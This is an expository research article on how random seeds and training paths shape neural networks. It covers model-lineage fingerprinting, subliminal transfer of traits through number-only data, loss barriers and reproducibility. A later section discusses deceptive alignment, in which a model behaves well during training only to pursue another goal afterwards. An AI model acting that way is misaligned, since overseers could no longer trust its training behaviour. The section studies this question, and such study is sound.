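Most research on the origins of language models is about whether someone built one model by further training another, rather than which random seed a model started from. A company might want to know this if it suspects that a competitor has copied its weights. A fine-tuned copy inherits nearly everything the original model learned, so it will resemble the original even if no trace of the original's random starting weights remains.

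Tong and colleagues also tested this using Llama 2, a family of models from Meta. They compared the 7-billion-weight model with five models that Meta and other developers had built by training it further.

| Descendant of Llama 2 | Tokens of further training | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-finance | 5 million | $10^{-41}$ |
| Vicuna | 370 million | $10^{-96}$ |
| WizardMath | 1.8 billion | $10^{-100}$ |
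| Meditron | 48 billion | 0.0005 |
| Code Llama | 500 billion | 0.002 |

All five pass, but none of these comparisons involves Llama 2's own random starting weights. They show that the test can recognise a parent model, but leave open whether anyone could match a 7-billion-weight model to its seed.

The last two rows also suggest that long training weakens the signal. After 500 billion tokens, the match with a fully trained parent was barely strong enough to pass. These models differ in more than the amount of training, but the trend makes it harder to assume that the much weaker match with a random start would survive a run of that length.

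The same distinction applies to the paper's larger benchmark of 58 models from six families. SeedPrints scored 0.992 out of 1 at separating descendants from unrelated models, while two methods that compare weights scored 0.994 and 0.995. Tong and colleagues (2026) write in the ICLR abstract that detection after fine-tuning is "considerably easier" and that tests limited to it may give a false sense of safety.

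Other methods for tracing a model's parent do equally well. *AWM* (Zeng et al., 2026) compared weight matrices and correctly classified all 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs of models, in under 30 seconds of computation.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) comes closer to the question of seeds because its null hypothesis is that two models started from independent random weights. It also uses a better baseline than a table of random numbers. If the starts were independent, reordering one model's hidden units would give an equally likely model. The real pair should therefore be no more similar than pairs made with reordered copies, and counting how many copies score higher gives an exact p-value. The method found every related pair among 210 pairs of public models. However, a low p-value can mean either a shared parent or a shared random start, and the related public models are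 mostly examples of shared parents.

### Telling models apart by their text

All of these methods need access to a model's weights or hidden layers. A company that sells access to a model usually shows customers only text, so it would be useful to know whether the seed leaves a trace in that text.

In *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025) trained models with 1 billion weights on 100 billion tokens. They then had each model continue a million snippets from web pages, and trained a classifier to identify which of three models had written a passage. Random guessing would be right 33.3% of the time.

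When the three models differed only in their starting weights, a classifier that counted words was right 38.0% of the time, and one based on a pretrained transformer was right 39.9% of the time. When the order of the training data also differed, the figures were 44.5% and 46.1%.

With an accuracy of 39.9%, the classifier is unreliable on a single passage, but 1,000 passages from the same model would usually be enough to identify which of the three models wrote them. The classifier would assign about 399 passages to the right model and about 300 to each of the others, a gap nearly four times its standard deviation.

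The classifier still cannot trace a model to its seed. It learned from a large collection of labelled text by each finished model, and it cannot link a passage to a set of random starting weights. Someone who knew the seed but had never seen the trained model could not use the classifier to identify that model's text.

The result for different starting weights also does not prove that models retain a memory of those weights, because even a tiny change early in training can lead to a different solution. As with image networks, the fair comparison is between models that share starting weights but not data order and models that share neither.

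Suzuki and colleagues also ran this comparison. Models that differed in both starting weights and data order were the easiest to distinguish. But for the classifier that counts words, changing only the data order had nearly the same effect as changing both, and they conclude that the starting weights hardly influence word frequencies. With only three models in each condition, the evidence that the text retains a memory of the starting weights is weak.

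Any trace of the seed fades with training. Suzuki and colleagues continued some runs to 1 trillion tokens, and the models became steadily harder to tell apart, whether they differed in their starting weights or in their data order. The correlation in SeedPrints levelled off instead, though over a far shorter run.

The seed also affects text much less than other differences between models do. The same kind of classifier was right 85.0% of the time for six public models from different developers, where guessing would give 16.7%. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (Sun, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reported 97.1% accuracy on five commercial chatbots. The differences these classifiers detect come mostly from training data and later tuning, so they aren't evidence about seeds.

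Shared training data can make models' outputs more similar than inherited weights do. In *TokenPrint*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) gave models 250 fixed prompts and measured how much their 20 most likely next tokens overlapped. The overlap was 0.48 for Pythia models of different sizes, which share training data but no weights. It was 0.39 for fine-tuned models and their parents, and 0.22 for models with no known connection. After a correction for shared vocabulary, the first two figures fell to 0.35 and 0.33. When Wu and colleagues searched for the parents of five models in this way, the true parent ranked first once and second four times. Outputs alone are unlikely to reveal a model's seed if they can't reliably identify its parent.

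### Independent tests and attempts at removal

Almost all the evidence that language models can be traced to their seeds comes from one group. Das and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both cite SeedPrints, but neither group repeated its experiment. Several developers have published language models trained from more than one seed, so an outside team that also had the starting weights could repeat the experiment without much difficulty by matching the models to those weights.

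Another gap is that Tong and colleagues tested only changes that developers make for ordinary reasons, such as fine-tuning, merging models and storing weights with fewer digits, and not deliberate attempts to hide a model's origin. A test that compares two models dimension by dimension works only if both keep their dimensions in the same order, and permutation symmetry allows that order to change without affecting the model's function. *Independence Tests for Language Models* proposes a separate test for this situation, which first matches the hidden units of the two models by their behaviour. This test does not give exact p-values, and it is meant to find shared ancestry in general.

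Traces in text are easier to disturb but can survive some editing. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) altered the wording and surface features of generated passages. This made it harder to identify which model had written them, but a substantial signal remained. However, their models differed in training or adaptation, and a trace that depends only on the seed is much weaker even before the text is altered.

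## Does the result of training depend on the path taken?

We can't tell from a faint trace of the seed whether different starting weights, or a different training path from the same weights, would have produced a model that behaves differently. In *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, Hebbar and Hubinger (2022) call this path dependence and define it as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of its training.

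Training can be more or less path-dependent, depending on what we compare. In the network $y=abx$, training from (0.5, 0.5) and from (2, −0.5) leads to different weights that compute the same function, so only the weights depend on the path. Two language models may give the same answers to every ordinary question but different answers to an unusual one.

### One valley after reordering

The loss rises along the straight line between two networks trained from different seeds. Goodfellow and colleagues suspected that such networks are equally good solutions that differ in how each broke the symmetry between its units. Entezari and colleagues later conjectured a strong version of this idea, that for any two networks SGD finds, some reordering of one network's hidden units removes the rise. If so, all solutions would lie in one valley of the loss after reordering, and the starting weights would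 mainly determine the order of the units.

The height of the rise is the loss barrier:

$$\max_{0\le\lambda\le1}\Big[L\big(\lambda\theta_1+(1-\lambda)\theta_2\big)-\lambda L(\theta_1)-(1-\lambda)L(\theta_2)\Big].$$

Reordering alone can create a barrier, as in the small network from the first section. With ReLU units, the weights (1, 3, 4, 2) compute $10x$ for positive $x$, and so does the reordered copy (3, 1, 2, 4). Their average, (2, 2, 3, 3), computes $12x$. If $10x$ is the right answer, both networks are perfect but the midpoint of the line between them is wrong. Putting the units back in the same order makes the two points coincide, which removes the barrier.

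A layer of 512 units has far too many orderings to try them all. In *Random initialisations performing above chance and how to find them*, Benzing, Schug and colleagues (2022) ran a set of images through both networks and recorded how strongly each unit responded to each image. They computed the similarity between every unit in one network and every unit in the other, then chose the pairing with the highest total. Taking the most similar pair first doesn't always give the highest total. Suppose unit A1 has a similarity of 0.9 with B1 and 0.8 with B2, while A2 has 0.7 with B1 and 0.1 with B2. Pairing A1 with B1 leaves A2 with B2, for a total of 1.0, but pairing A1 with B2 and A2 with B1 gives 1.5. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, finds the best total efficiently. Because it maximises similarity rather than minimising the barrier, a barrier that remains may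 only mean that a better ordering exists.

Benzing and colleagues trained fully connected networks, in which every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next, for five epochs with AdamW. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small images of clothing, matching greatly lowered the barrier, and removed it in wide enough networks. Some of the barrier remained in narrower and deeper networks.

They then applied the ordering they had found for two trained networks to those networks' starting weights. Each set of starting weights performed at chance on its own, but the average of the two after reordering performed significantly above chance. Averaging more than two networks improved performance further.

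The ordering adds information, so this result does not show that random weights already contained part of the solution. Benzing and colleagues also found a suitable ordering without training the networks, by using the direction in which training would first move the weights. The method selects one ordering, from an enormous number, that places the average of two random networks in a useful direction.

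The result is also some evidence of memory. If a unit's role after training were unrelated to its starting weights, an ordering based on the trained units would have worked no better than any other when applied to the untrained networks.

The conjecture holds less well for convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across a whole image. Benzing and colleagues still found a notable barrier in most of their settings, even in wide networks, and it grew with the learning rate. The averaged starting weights performed at about chance level. Ainsworth and colleagues, working on the same question at the same time, found that the barrier between ResNet-18 networks shrank and began to disappear as the networks got wider. But they also constructed a small network and an artificial dataset for which the conjecture is false, so it describes a tendency of wide networks rather than a rule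 about everything SGD finds.

Two networks in the same valley can still have different weights. In *Training trajectories, mini-batch losses and the curious role of the learning rate*, Sandler, Zhmoginov and colleagues (2023) followed two runs that shared an early period of training and then continued independently. The distance from one run to the other's final weights fell steadily and then levelled off at a fixed value. In their simplest model, batch noise keeps both runs on a shell around the same minimum, with a radius proportional to the square root of the learning rate, and the runs never meet.

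### Training as sampling

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, gave a different reason why the path might matter little. If you drew random weights over and over, without training, and kept only the networks that fit every training example, some functions would turn up far more often than others because far more settings of the weights produce them. They argued that SGD finds each function with roughly the same probability as this random sampling would.

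Let $P(f)$ be the probability that random weights produce the function $f$, and let $P(S)$ be the probability that they fit the training set $S$. For any function that fits,

$$P(f\mid S)=\frac{P(f)}{P(S)} .$$

Suppose only three functions fit the training data, and a random network has probabilities of $10^{-6}$, $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-9}$ of computing them. Among the random networks that fit the data, 98.9% compute the first function, 1% the second and 0.1% the third. If training produces the functions in these proportions, nearly every run ends at the first one.

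Drawing random weights until they fitted a real dataset would take far too long, so Mingard and colleagues estimated these probabilities with an approximation that is exact for infinitely wide networks. They then typically trained between 10,000 and a million networks per setting, stopping each one when it first classified all its training examples correctly. They counted how often each function appeared, where a function is a list of yes-or-no labels for the test examples. The estimates and counts agreed closely for several architectures, datasets and optimisers. The probabilities varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude, and the most probable functions were simple ones that made few errors.

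Even perfect agreement between the sampling view and training results would not show that training erases the effect of the starting weights. Mingard and colleagues describe a function's probability under training as the size of its basin of attraction, meaning the set of starting weights that lead to it. If 60% of starting weights lead to one function and 40% to another, the overall frequencies are fixed, but each network's function could still depend entirely on its starting weights. The sampling view predicts how much runs will vary, but not whether the variation comes from the starting weights or from the order of the data.

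Experiments by Das and colleagues contradict a stronger reading, that the preferences of random networks determine the result of training whatever the recipe. Normalisation makes the classifications of an untrained ResNet-9 almost independent of its initialisation scale, so random networks at all 25 scales should have practically the same preferences. Yet slow SGD did far better on test images when it started from small weights than from large ones. Mingard and colleagues don't claim the stronger reading either. They call the preferences of random networks the first-order influence and report smaller effects from the optimiser, batch size and learning rate.

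Changing the distribution of starting weights can also have a large effect. *How You Start Matters for Generalization* (2022) compared ordinary random starts with high-bandwidth ones, for which the network's output varies rapidly as its input changes. The networks fitted all the CIFAR-10 training images from both kinds of start. On test images, VGG-16 scored 88.2% from an ordinary start and 71.6% from a high-bandwidth one, while ConvMixer fell from 86.7% to 49.3%. This is consistent with the sampling view, since a different distribution of starting weights favours different functions. But it also means that agreement between networks trained from ordinary seeds is weak evidence about starts that an ordinary random generator would never produce.

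### One changed weight

Kwok and colleagues measured sensitivity to the path most directly, in the experiments where changing one weight led two otherwise identical networks to separate solutions. They trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 up to a chosen step, copied it and slightly disturbed one copy. Both copies then finished training on the same batches with the same augmentation, so only the disturbance could make them diverge. The disturbance was either the gradient from one extra batch or random noise, and they expressed its size as a fraction of the size of the starting weights.

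At the very start of training, a disturbance of 0.01% led to a large loss barrier between the finished networks. The same disturbances produced much smaller barriers when they came just 0.5% of the way through training. Halfway through, only a very large disturbance, about 10% of the size of the starting weights, produced any barrier.

Matching the hidden units did not lower these barriers, although it often lowers them between networks from different starts. One likely reason is that the two copies had kept their units in nearly the same order, so there was little to rearrange. The copies also represented images differently in their last layers, by a measure that ignores the order of the units. Averaging the copies' outputs gave a more accurate classifier when these representations differed more, so the disturbance had changed what the networks learned and not only how they stored it.

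Sensitivity also depends on the architecture and training settings. Larger batches, a longer warm-up (the period in which the learning rate rises from near zero) and a wider, shallower network all made training more stable, while Adam and weight decay made it less stable. Even the wide network with the long warm-up had barriers after a disturbance at the start of training.

Pretrained networks tolerate disturbances orders of magnitude larger, but longer pretraining doesn't always increase that tolerance. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, an older language model, from checkpoints at 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps. On two of the five language tasks, the last checkpoint gave the largest barriers.

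Two groups had already found in 2020 that networks behave differently early in training. Frankle and colleagues copied networks at various points and trained the copies on different batch orders. Copies made after an early unstable period ended without a barrier between them. Fort and colleagues, in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, found a similar change and connected it with the early movement of the tangent kernel. In both experiments, the batch noise continued until the end of training. Kwok and colleagues removed this noise, so they could show that a single tiny disturbance is enough to create a barrier and measure how large the disturbance has to be at each stage.

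### Sensitivity can erase the start

If changing one starting weight changes the trained network, the result depends on the starting weights when everything else stays fixed. But in ordinary training, the batches also vary between runs. A process that magnifies tiny changes in the starting weights will also magnify tiny changes in the batches, so two runs from the same starting weights can end up far apart.

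An extreme example of this is a process that doubles a number between 0 and 1 at each step and drops the whole-number part. Two starts that differ by a millionth are about half a unit apart after 19 steps, so even a tiny change in the start greatly changes where the number goes. Suppose the process also adds random noise of about a millionth at every step. The position after 30 steps still depends on the start and on all the noise added since, but it gives practically no information about the start, because the doubling has magnified the noise as well.

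Kwok and colleagues found that the distance between their copies of a network did not grow exponentially, as it would in a chaotic system, and the sensitive period is short. So the starting weights may keep some consistent influence, even though the batches can change the course of training.

*The FID Lottery* (2026) measured how much the starting weights affect the results of training SiT-B/2, an image generator, by combining 10 sets of starting weights with 15 choices of data order and training noise. It scored each network by FID, which measures how far generated images are from real ones. When only the starting weights changed, the standard deviation in FID was about 67% of that between fully independent runs.

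Most of a start's luck did not carry over to other data orders and noise. Averaged over the 15 choices, the ten starts' scores ranged only from 34.49 to 35.27, a range of 0.78 points, whereas fully independent runs had differed by up to 1.66. *The FID Lottery* calls the starts "nearly interchangeable" after averaging, which is slightly too strong. Judging by the spread of the independent runs, the averages would typically have a range of only about 0.3 points if the starts had no consistent effect. The starting weights therefore had a small effect of their own and a larger one that depended on the data order and noise used with them.

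### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Language models provide an unusual test of what networks that start from the same weights still share after training. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. They instructed one copy of a model, the teacher, to love a particular animal and had it continue lists of numbers. They then trained a second copy, the student, on the replies that contained only numbers. The student often acquired the teacher's preference, although its training data never mentioned an animal.

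Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, repeated this with a cat-loving teacher and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with about 7 billion weights. The original model named the cat as its favourite animal in 3.1% of answers. This share was 2.9% after training on numbers from a teacher without the preference, and 91.1% after training on numbers from the cat-loving teacher.

They also ran a smaller version of the experiment on MNIST, in which the shared start really is a set of random weights. The teacher has ten outputs for the digits and some extra, untrained outputs. After the teacher learns to read digits in the usual way, the student learns to copy only the teacher's extra outputs, on images of pure noise. The student never saw a digit or a label in training, yet it classified 75.16% of real digits correctly when it shared the teacher's starting weights, compared with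 9.52%, no better than guessing, when it did not.

Copying the teacher's extra output helps a student with digits only when the two networks' output weights correspond. Suppose the teacher has one hidden unit with the value 3, and its weights are 1 for the extra output and 2 for the digit output, so the outputs are 3 and 6. A student with the same weights can match the extra output only by setting its hidden unit to 3, which also makes its digit output 6. A student with weights of −1 and 2 must set its hidden unit to −3, which makes its digit output −6. In line with this, a student from the shared start still reached 73.11% when Li and colleagues froze its output weights and trained only the layers below them.

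Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about a shared start, and its core is short. Let $\Delta$ be the change that training made to the teacher's weights, and let $J$ hold the gradients of the copied outputs at the shared start. If $\Delta$ is small, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$. A student that reduces the squared difference takes the step $\eta J^{\top}J\Delta$, and

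$$\Delta\cdot\big(\eta J^{\top}J\Delta\big)=\eta\,\|J\Delta\|^2\ \ge\ 0 .$$

The student's step therefore never points away from the teacher's, whatever inputs they use. If $\Delta$ was one gradient step on the teacher's task, the student's step also either improves performance on that task or leaves it unchanged.

The result assumes that the teacher and student share a start, that the teacher has moved only slightly from it (a single step in the idealised version), and that the student takes a small step. It gives a direction but not a size, since $J\Delta$ could be close to zero. It also doesn't rule out transfer between models with different starts. Real teachers take many steps, so Li and colleagues tracked the student throughout its training on MNIST. Its steps showed a weak, noisy but persistent tendency towards better digit reading when it shared the teacher's start, and almost no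 such tendency when it didn't.

### When teacher and student start apart

In most of the language-model experiments, the models share a pretrained starting point rather than a random initialisation. If transfer between unrelated models fails, the cause could therefore be different data or architecture as easily as different starting weights.

*Beyond Owls* (2026) trained students on answers to everyday instructions from a teacher that was good at counting letters. A student with the same base model as the teacher gained up to 32.5 percentage points in letter counting. A different model, Nemotron-3-Nano, gained almost nothing from a Qwen teacher's answers, scoring 9.5% compared with 9.3% for its control.

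*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank et al., 2026) found that a single direction in the teacher's internal values carries nearly all of the effect. Removing that direction while the teacher wrote its data almost eliminated the transfer. Adding it to a model with no instruction about the animal was enough to cause transfer. Such a direction is defined in one model's internal coordinates, and another model may use the same coordinates for something else.

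*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) adds that teacher and student need the same internal links between a preference and its side effects on numbers. If similar training data doesn't produce these links in both models, they have to come from shared starting weights. If the data does produce them, a preference could pass between models that started from different weights.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found many exceptions. They used Pythia models with 160 million weights, whose developers had varied the starting weights and the data order. They retrained two of these models after discovering that the published ones meant to have different starting weights had the same ones. They also used OLMo models with 1 billion weights, some of which had been trained on different text. For each pair of models, they trained students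 under many settings on numbers generated by a teacher biased toward an animal, and counted how often a student preferred that animal more strongly than any control student did.

| What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median gain among them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: the whole model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia: starting weights, not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia: data order, not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
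| Pythia: neither | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo: the whole model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo: starting weights, not text | 37% | 2.1 |
| OLMo: text, not starting weights | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo: neither | 37% | 2.5 |

Preferences transferred in every row, so transfer does not require shared starting weights. But Pythia models that shared only their starting weights passed on preferences much more readily than those that shared neither starting weights nor data order. This suggests that even after 143,000 steps of pretraining, the starting weights still affected how the models responded to new training. The evidence comes from only a few sets of starting weights, and the percentages depend on which settings Tang and colleagues tried. Among the OLMo models, sharing starting weights gave no advantage when the training text differed, so training on different text may have erased the effect of those weights.

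A further experiment by Tang and colleagues may explain how preferences pass between models with unrelated starting weights. They replaced the teacher's lists with numbers drawn independently, keeping only how often each number came up. In the Pythia models, these lists still produced 40–92% of the original transfer within the same model, compared with 5–36% in OLMo. Models that learn from similar text may come to associate the same numbers with the same words, even if their starting weights differ.

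A teacher and student that have identical weights before fine-tuning don't always show strong transfer. When Tang and colleagues used early Pythia checkpoints as both teacher and student, transfer was weak, and it rose sharply only with checkpoints from later in pretraining. The theorem predicts the direction of the student's first steps, but those steps may be too small to change an answer.

The training method also matters. Many of these experiments use low-rank adapters, which freeze the pretrained weights and add a correction that can change each weight matrix in only a few directions. The number of directions is called the rank. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) concluded that the effect depends on these adapters, because it was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights.

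That conclusion was too strong. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) chose the best learning rate for each rank and found that transfer fell steadily as the rank rose. With 25,800 number lists, a rank-1 student named the cat 87% of the time, while a student with all its weights trained did so 3% of the time. Full training could also pass on the preference, but it needed orders of magnitude more data. Tang and colleagues also observed transfer with full training and plain SGD.

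Nief and colleagues' other main finding is that a test for transfer can miss a preference if its prompt differs from the one used in training. One of their students trained with a standard instruction that called it ChatGPT. It mentioned the wolf, its teacher's favourite, in 97.9% of its answers when tested with the same instruction, but in 0.9% when tested with one that called it Qwen.

### Path dependence and deceptive alignment

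AI safety researchers care about path dependence because they want to know which of several well-behaved models training will produce. In the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Evan Hubinger considered a model that behaves well in training only to get through it and pursue some other goal later. Throughout training, this model would behave the same as one with the intended goal. Which of the two training produces then depends on what else the process favours, and Hubinger analysed this separately for high and low path dependence.

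If path dependence is high, different training runs can produce very different models, and the order in which a model learns things matters. Early in training, a model might pursue a rough substitute for the intended goal, such as moving right in a game where the goal is to reach a coin that is always on the right. If training perfects the goal before the model understands that it is in training, deception would not improve performance further, and the intended goal should last. Hubinger considered this order unlikely for complex goals because refining a rough goal and learning about the world both bring diminishing returns. Training should therefore improve the two together, and the model would probably understand that it is in training before its goal was perfect.

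With low path dependence, similar training processes reach essentially the same simple solution, whatever happened early on. The result then depends on which kind of model is the simplest that fits the training data. Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence but thought both low and high path dependence were very much possible.

Hebbar and Hubinger explain that high path dependence would make early interventions more powerful and tests in the middle of training more informative, because the properties found then should persist. But laboratories might have to copy one another's training procedures very closely to get the same result. With low path dependence, small differences between laboratories would matter less, but a late reorganisation of the model could remove the properties found in an early test.

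Most of the evidence in the talk is weaker than it looks. As evidence of high path dependence, Hubinger cited copies of BERT that were fine-tuned on the same data but performed very differently on other test material. These copies started with the same pretrained weights, so their differences mostly show sensitivity to the path taken. As evidence of low path dependence, he cited grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and, much later, learns the exact rule for an arithmetic task. But an exact rule gives the same answers however a network reaches it, and most tasks don't have one. He also cited later work by Mingard's group, which found similar frequencies of functions on test images, but this can't show whether a particular network would have turned out differently with different starting weights.

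A later paper, *Same features, different encodings*, also looked inside the networks. It induced both grokking and steady learning on each of three tasks: modular addition, recognising MNIST digits, and recognising the phases of a simple model of magnetism. Both routes led to the same features in different encodings, so the path affected how the networks stored the features more than which features they learned.

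Hebbar and Hubinger list eight properties that might make up path dependence, including variation between runs, the persistence of early structures and sensitivity to early interventions. They suspected, but had not proved, that these properties occur together, and newer evidence suggests that some can occur without the others. The networks of Kwok and colleagues varied greatly between runs but settled early, so a test after the first few percent of training might predict a good deal about the final network. However, when changing a single weight is enough to redirect a run, researchers could easily change the outcome by intervening early without being able to choose the new one. The late rise in subliminal transfer in Pythia also shows that a model can acquire an important property long after an early test.

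One reader of their post objected to treating path dependence as high or low across all training, and proposed asking about each training process separately. A co-author agreed, and added that developers could therefore try to change how path-dependent a process is. The image experiments support this, since the harm from Liu and colleagues' random-label starts persisted under plain SGD but disappeared with a standard training recipe. None of these experiments measured anything like a goal, though, and a recipe that brings every start to the same test accuracy could still produce models that behave differently in situations nobody tested.

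## What does this mean for reproducing a result?

Someone who repeats a training run may want the same final weights bit for bit, the same measured performance, or the same scientific conclusion. Each goal has different requirements for the starting weights.

Reproducing the same trained weights requires the original starting weights, because changing even one can lead training to a different solution. If only the performance has to match, new random weights of the same kind and initialisation scale are usually enough. In the slow SGD runs of Das and colleagues, the scale alone changed accuracy by 26 points. A conclusion such as "method A beats method B" should hold for new starting weights, so repeating the experiment with the original ones tests it only weakly.

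### Four sources of variation

Runs with the same data, architecture and settings can still differ in four ways.

| Source | What differs between runs | How to keep it the same |
|---|---|---|
| Initialisation | The starting weights | Save the weights and reload them |
| Data order | Which examples share a batch, and when the network sees them | Save the order, or give it its own seed |
| Augmentation and dropout | How each image is altered, and which units training switches off at each step | Give each its own seed |
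| Hardware arithmetic | The last digits of sums | Fix the order of every addition |

One seed often controls every source of variation between runs except the arithmetic, but not always. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), the seed set the starting weights and dropout but was not passed to the code that shuffled the data, so runs with different seeds used the same batches in the same order. The paper discloses this and treats the spread it measured as a lower limit on the full spread.

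### Why the same seed can give different weights

Computers round the result of nearly every operation, so the order of additions can change the total. In the usual 32-bit format, 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 + 1 gives 1 when the computer works from left to right. If it first combines −100,000,000 and 1, the result rounds back to −100,000,000 and the total is 0. Graphics processors split long sums into many parts and add them in an order that depends on the hardware. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) lists other causes, such as software that picks its algorithm automatically. The resulting differences start in the last digits, but early training can magnify them.

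PyTorch, a widely used training library, has a deterministic mode that helps on a single machine. Its guarantee covers only one release on one platform, as *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) points out.

Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, went further and trained a language model with 1.6 billion weights so that other kinds of hardware can reproduce every step exactly. They fixed the order of addition in every sum and made the order of the training data independent of the number of machines. They also replaced the random number generators, because an ordinary processor, an NVIDIA chip and an Apple chip produce different numbers from the same seed. Anyone can now replay a single training step and check it against the published record.

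The reproducible training run was about five times slower than an optimised version on the same cluster. This understates the slowdown, because the reproducible run used 8-bit arithmetic and the optimised one used 16-bit. When both used 16-bit arithmetic, the reproducible run was nearly nine times slower.

Exact reproduction can prove that a training recipe produced a particular set of weights, but it can't show what the recipe would have produced from different starting weights. It may also be unnecessary for matching a score. In *The Token Before the Value Is the Key* (2026), retraining one small language model with the same seed changed its perplexity only from 39.54 to 39.50, while the standard deviation between seeds was 2.25. This was a single repeat, but it suggests rounding doesn't always matter as much as the seed.

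### The crossed design

To isolate the effect of initialisation, researchers can choose several sets of starting weights and several data orders, then train a network for every combination. The score of the network with start $i$ and order $j$ is

$$y_{ij}=\mu+a_i+b_j+c_{ij},$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $a_i$ is the effect of the start, $b_j$ is the effect of the order, and $c_{ij}$ is whatever is peculiar to that combination. Suppose two starts and two orders give these accuracies:

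| | Order 1 | Order 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start A | 94.4% | 94.0% | 94.2% |
| Start B | 94.0% | 94.4% | 94.2% |

Start A looks 0.4 points better with order 1 alone and 0.4 points worse with order 2 alone. The starting weights affect each result, but neither start is better in itself. With one run per combination, $c_{ij}$ also contains noise from dropout and arithmetic, and measuring that noise requires repeating some combinations.

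The same equation helps explain why studies disagree about which source of variation matters most. Changing only the starting weights produces the variance of $a$ plus the variance of $c$, and changing only the data order produces the variance of $b$ plus the variance of $c$. Together, the two results count $c$ twice, so they can add up to more than the total variance. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, cites one study in which fixing the starting weights made runs more alike but fixing the data order did not, and another in which the data order mattered more.

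Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, found a pattern similar to the one in the table. They trained 278 small transformers on statements about the geometry of 5,175 cities, varying only the seed. All the final losses fell within a 5% band. They then fine-tuned each network on a new task using cities from the same region. Accuracy on test questions that mixed regions ranged from 7% to 50%.

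For ten of these seeds, they combined every start with every data order, training 90 new networks. A seed's original score had almost no correlation with how well its start did with other orders (−0.12) or how well its order did with other starts (0.02). The start of the best original network averaged only 15% with other orders. With only ten starts, a moderate correlation could have been missed, but a network's score seems to have depended mostly on the particular combination of start and order.

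### Recording a run's history

Starting weights are only one part of a training run's history. The survey *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (Sevetlidis and Pavlidis, January 2026) classifies the other parts by where they come from, how long they last, and whether a researcher can inspect or reset them. Their sources include the optimiser's running averages, the data order, the path through weight space, stored examples, and teacher networks that guide training. A gradient loses half its influence on the running average in about seven steps when momentum is 0.9, and in 693 steps when it is 0.999.

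The survey defines memory as any dependence of the next update on something other than the current weights and batch. Initialisation memory is different, because the starting weights affect the next update through the current weights. The survey has no separate category for it.

The measurement procedure proposed by Sevetlidis and Pavlidis still applies. They suggest saving the complete training state at some step, making two copies and changing one thing in one of them. Both copies then train on identical batches with identical augmentation for a fixed period. The researcher compares their predictions on a fixed set of inputs, lets both finish training, compares them again, and repeats the procedure with several seeds. To study initialisation, the copies would have to differ from step 0, with different starting weights and the same batches. Repeating this for several data orders gives the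 crossed design.

They also recommend separate, named random streams for initialisation, data order and augmentation, and a short code computed from the data order so that others can verify that order. Researchers who resume or fine-tune a network should report whether they kept or reset the optimiser's running averages.

### What language models show across seeds

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest public set of repeated language-model runs. It extends the Pythia family to ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Each run lasted 143,000 steps. The seed changed the starting weights and the data together. Even the training sequences differed between runs, because the program shuffled the documents before cutting them into sequences.

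Average accuracy was similar across seeds, but individual answers were not. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa=\frac{\text{observed agreement}-\text{chance agreement}}{1-\text{chance agreement}} .$$

Agreement between models, measured by kappa, peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, then fell to about 0.5 and stayed there. If chance agreement is 25%, as it is when answers to four-choice questions are evenly spread, a kappa of 0.5 means that two models choose the same answer 62.5% of the time. These models are weak, so some of their disagreement probably comes from guessing.

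Two of the 50 runs were clear outliers, with sudden spikes in the loss and poor final accuracy. Both had 410 million weights.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, used five of the ten seeds to follow whole predictions instead of chosen answers. At 4,662 positions in held-out text, they compared the probabilities $p$ and $q$ that two models gave to every possible next token, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

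$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_s p(s)\log\frac{p(s)}{q(s)} .$$

If one model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the other gives 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence is about 0.04. It is zero only when the predictions are identical.

Until about step 16, all the models spread their probability almost evenly across tokens. They became much more alike by step 256, as they learned how common each token is. Between steps 256 and 2,000, every model kept improving, but they moved apart again because they began to use context in different ways. After that they slowly converged. Larger models did so faster, while the smallest ended about as far apart as they had begun.

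The models' predictions agreed most on frequent words and function words such as "the". On rare tokens, the trained models differed more than the untrained ones had. This fits Breuel's idea about rare examples, but the different data could also have caused it.

Van der Wal's group also released 160-million-weight models that vary only the starting weights or only the data order. Using these models, *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) found that how much each kind of text contributes to learning may depend somewhat more on data order than on initialisation. The comparison would understate the effect of initialisation if it included the published models that Tang and colleagues had to retrain because those models had identical starting weights.

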